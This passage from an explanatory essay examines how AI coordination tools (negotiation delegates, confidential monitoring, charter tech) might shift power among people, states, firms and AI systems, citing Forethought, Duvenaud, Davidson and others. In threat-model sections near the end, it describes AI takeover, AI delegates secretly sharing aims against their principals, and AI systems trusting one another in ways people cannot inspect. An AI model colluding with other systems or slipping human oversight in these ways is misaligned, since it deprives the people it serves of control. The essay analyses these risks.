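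The uneven performance of today's agent teams fits Barnett's expectation that perfect coordination won't arrive suddenly. But gradual improvement can have sudden effects. In the model by Imas and colleagues, all the human specialists lose their jobs at once. Barnett's argument also leaves people exposed after the handover, because if AI systems keep improving, people may face a much more united group when they have less power to reverse the handover.

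David Duvenaud questions whether people would feel much urgency early on. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said the first years might be very pleasant for most people, with cheaper goods and much better services, even as they could be losing influence. The frightening phase would come later, when the machine economy had grown so large that people had to compete with it for something basic, such as land or energy. He admitted that he had no decisive argument that people would lose their income, and thought they might keep a small share forever. But if he is right about the order, people would feel the strongest reason to act after losing most of their leverage.

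Better measurement could give people an earlier warning. Duvenaud described a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. Another project would train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and compare their forecasts with what actually happened. If the forecasts proved reliable, newer models might help people judge a policy before it does damage. That would strengthen Davidson's case, but it would not justify waiting to build the measurements.

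### Institutions that keep their old pace

Technology can speed up without elections, court cases or treaty talks speeding up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through a century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. One of its examples is the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine. The regulator held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice, which faster analysis of the results would not have shortened.

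Some of these delays protect people. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led the US government to a riskier decision. Kempkey and colleagues note that no proxy war led to direct war between great powers during the Cold War, which they attribute partly to leaders having hours to decide. An AI adviser could help a president understand more in an hour, but the president would still need time to consult allies and change her mind.

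Treaties are particularly vulnerable because they can take years to conclude. If states take three years to negotiate and ratify the pact in the illustration, the gain from cheating grows from 10 points to 80. A penalty that looked severe when talks began would be far too small when the pact took effect. Negotiators could write in a penalty that rises with AI capabilities, but they would have to agree on how to measure those capabilities.

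*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing deal-making tools now, and removing rules that would make it needlessly hard for governments to use them. It also suggests postponing some decisions until better AI can help. For example, states could agree to delay sending probes to settle space beyond the Solar System.

Slowing AI development would help in a similar way. If the gain from cheating doubled every two years instead of every year, while monitoring improved as before, the pact would fail in year four instead of year two. The states would have two more years to raise the penalty or learn to detect cheating sooner. But they would also have to reach and enforce an agreement to slow down, which governments and companies failed to do in 2026.

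### Who gets the tools first

Businesses will probably adopt the tools before governments do. Forethought expects firms to pay for faster negotiation, arbitration and networking because these are profitable, and expects diplomats to move more slowly, although diplomacy may be where the tools matter most. Complicated negotiations could also require a lot of expensive computing. By default, the tools could therefore help wealthy parties most and do little for whole societies.

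Confidential monitoring has an even weaker market. It may need a large investment up front, and many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. If two rivals verify that neither has automated its army, their neighbours are safer too, but no company can charge the neighbours for that. So Forethought wants governments and philanthropists to fund it.

Suppose the states in the illustration adopt the better monitoring tools a year late, so that a cheat still has a 60 per cent chance of escape in year one. The expected penalty stays at 16 while the gain from cheating rises to 20, so the pact fails before the inspectors have the new tools.

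Equal access to AI coordination tools could help large groups more than small ones. It is already much easier for four company directors to meet than for 40,000 nurses. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests often find it easier to act together, and that tyrants have tried to limit people's networks. Tools as good as the directors' could help the nurses overcome some of their disadvantage.

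Governments might not let citizens have the AI tools they would need to coordinate. Duvenaud expects states to keep the most capable AI for themselves and give citizens versions too weak to organise a coup or an effective protest. He argues that states can tolerate civil disobedience today partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing else to do, he thinks the authorities would crack down. Wiblin said it seemed contradictory that people would lose political power just as they became better at making trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability would provoke the crackdown, and that the government would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work.

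A government could have a reason to ban tools that help citizens organise. Citizens would be better able to resist a ban while the state still needed their work. This is speculation about future governments, and a democracy with strong courts might behave differently.

### Cartels, coups and armed groups

AI that checks whether parties are keeping an agreement could also help criminals cooperate. Suppose four cement makers illegally agree to keep prices high. Each could win customers by secretly offering discounts, and the others couldn't sue without exposing themselves. If an AI inspector read every firm's invoices and reported only whether each had kept to the agreed price, secret discounts would become riskier and the cartel more stable. Keeping the rest of the inspected data secret makes inspection acceptable to rival states, but it would also help hide the cartel from regulators.

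Coup plotters have trouble finding one another. An officer might join a coup if fifty others did, but she could go to prison for asking the wrong person. A confidential service that revealed names only after enough people had joined would reduce her risk. It would also help staff who wanted to refuse a dangerous order together but feared speaking up alone. Better secrecy would help both groups, so it isn't enough to make the service safe.

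Charter tech, which helps people foresee the effects of proposed rules, has a similar problem. Software that finds a loophole in a constitution could help a legislature close it or a president exploit it. Forethought thinks such software could still be very beneficial if many people have it, because defenders could then look for the same flaws as attackers. Forethought also worries that automated coordination might replace the informal kind that rewards people for being considerate. A trader who depends on her reputation has reason to be fairer than her contracts require, but she may have less reason if an AI system enforces every contract.

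There is little evidence on whether AI helps armed groups coordinate. States have needed decades of training, funding and supplying weapons to build networks of allied fighters, and Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten this process. They consider it a realistic possibility that this would increase the number, success and severity of terrorist attacks, but they are least confident about this route to terrorism. They know of no case where AI has enabled groups to work together in a way that wasn't feasible before.

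Kempkey and colleagues have better evidence that dangerous skills spread between people than they have for their argument about AI coordination. In Mexico, drone attacks by cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues say armed groups have so far passed on human skill from conflict zones rather than AI knowledge. The coordination argument also assumes that armed groups will obtain sufficiently capable systems, which could happen if developers keep releasing models that anyone can download.

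### Forethought's case for building some of the tools

Forethought does not recommend speeding up every coordination tool. It wants developers to concentrate on "defence-favoured" ones, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone exploit others. It gives three reasons to go ahead despite the risks:

- The benefits could be very large, and people could use the tools to coordinate against cartels and coups.
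- The tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, perhaps with less care and for fewer people.
- Some uses have little potential for abuse, such as open facilitation of a group's decisions or charter tech that everyone can use.

The second reason is most persuasive for negotiation and networking tools, which companies already have a commercial reason to build, but extra funding also makes less difference there. Funding could make a large difference to confidential monitoring, but that makes it harder for a funder to argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Forethought calls the overall balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more analysis.

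Funders could favour tools whose users don't need to hide their agreements. Two states can announce a pact to keep officers in charge of weapons while keeping the weapons' details secret, but a cartel has to hide the agreement itself. A monitoring service could therefore publish its clients' names and the kind of promise it checks, without publishing the evidence. Criminals could still build their own service, but the best-known one would be less useful to them. Publishing this information would also deter some legitimate users, such as workers who feared dismissal for organising.

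AI could also help outsiders notice harmful agreements. In a companion set of proposals, Forethought describes AI systems that give everyone professional-quality political analysis from public information, so that self-serving moves become easy to see. Such systems might detect that four firms' prices had stopped responding to costs. They would be less useful against plotters who left no public trace.

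### Keeping power from AI and from everyone else

A small group could use all of these tools successfully and leave most people powerless. Imagine that the leaders of two states and three AI companies want to keep AI systems from taking control. They could proceed as follows:

1. AI delegates negotiate a division of territory, money and computing power that all five leaders accept.
2. Inspectors check that each leader can still overrule her own AI systems, and the other four punish anyone who gives up that ability.
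3. The leaders restrict powerful AI to themselves, on the grounds that wider access would be dangerous.
4. They automate the work, policing and administration for which they used to need everyone else.

The agreement would prevent a transfer of power to AI systems because people could still reverse or refuse the systems' decisions, but only five people could do so. Their inspectors could truthfully report that humans were in charge, and the rest of the population could not use strikes, boycotts or an army to object.

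The leaders need not plan this from the start. Davidson thinks elites might let competition and cultural change continue while everyone else loses power. The people best able to stop the process would be benefiting from it, so his point that everyone would have a strong reason to stop a universal loss of power would not apply here.

People might also use AI to seize power before AI could take it for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems could take over more easily with help from people who are already powerful, so ambitious people might succeed with less capable systems. Better AI would then arrive too late to restore the balance of power, because those people would control it.

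The paper recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and giving many parties access to leading AI models. This would make it harder for five leaders to shut everyone else out, but it would also mean that more parties have to keep any agreement to limit AI. If each party independently has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that all of them keep it that year is about 90 per cent with five parties and 36 per cent with fifty.

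Davidson expects power to be concentrated enough to make agreement easier, but the same concentration would make the agreement dangerous for everyone else. One compromise would be to let a few governments and companies enforce limits on AI while courts, legislatures and unions kept enough power to challenge them. Those bodies would need some influence that didn't depend on the goodwill of the governments and companies, and they would have to secure it before automation made their members' work unnecessary.

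### When people gain more than AI systems

People can improve at coordination and still fall behind AI systems. In the model of firms by Imas and colleagues, suppose better tools raise people's coordination score from 0.75 to 0.85, while better training raises AI systems' score from 0.7 to 0.95. The best size for an all-human firm then grows from 6 workers to about 11, while the best size for an all-AI firm grows from about 5 to 34.

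Which side gains more depends on the following conditions:

| What matters | People gain more if | People gain less if |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The tools work while employers and states still need people | The tools arrive after automation has removed that need |
| Deterrence | Inspectors catch cheats in time to take the gain away, or penalties grow with the gain | Cheats keep a gain that outgrows every penalty |
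| Access | Unions, citizens and small states have delegates as good as anyone's | Large firms and security services get better ones first |
| Loyalty | Each delegate serves its own principal | Delegates share an aim that their principals don't |
| Inspection | People can check AI systems as well as the systems can check one another | AI systems trust one another through proofs or tests that people can't follow |
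| Commitment | People can make firm promises and still correct mistakes | Only AI systems that nobody can overrule can make promises that others believe |

Governments could improve timing, deterrence and access with money and laws, if they chose to. Loyalty, inspection and commitment depend more on research that may not succeed in time. Meeting one condition may also help little if another is unmet. A union could have a delegate as capable as the employer's and still lose if both delegates secretly preferred that the union's members be replaced.
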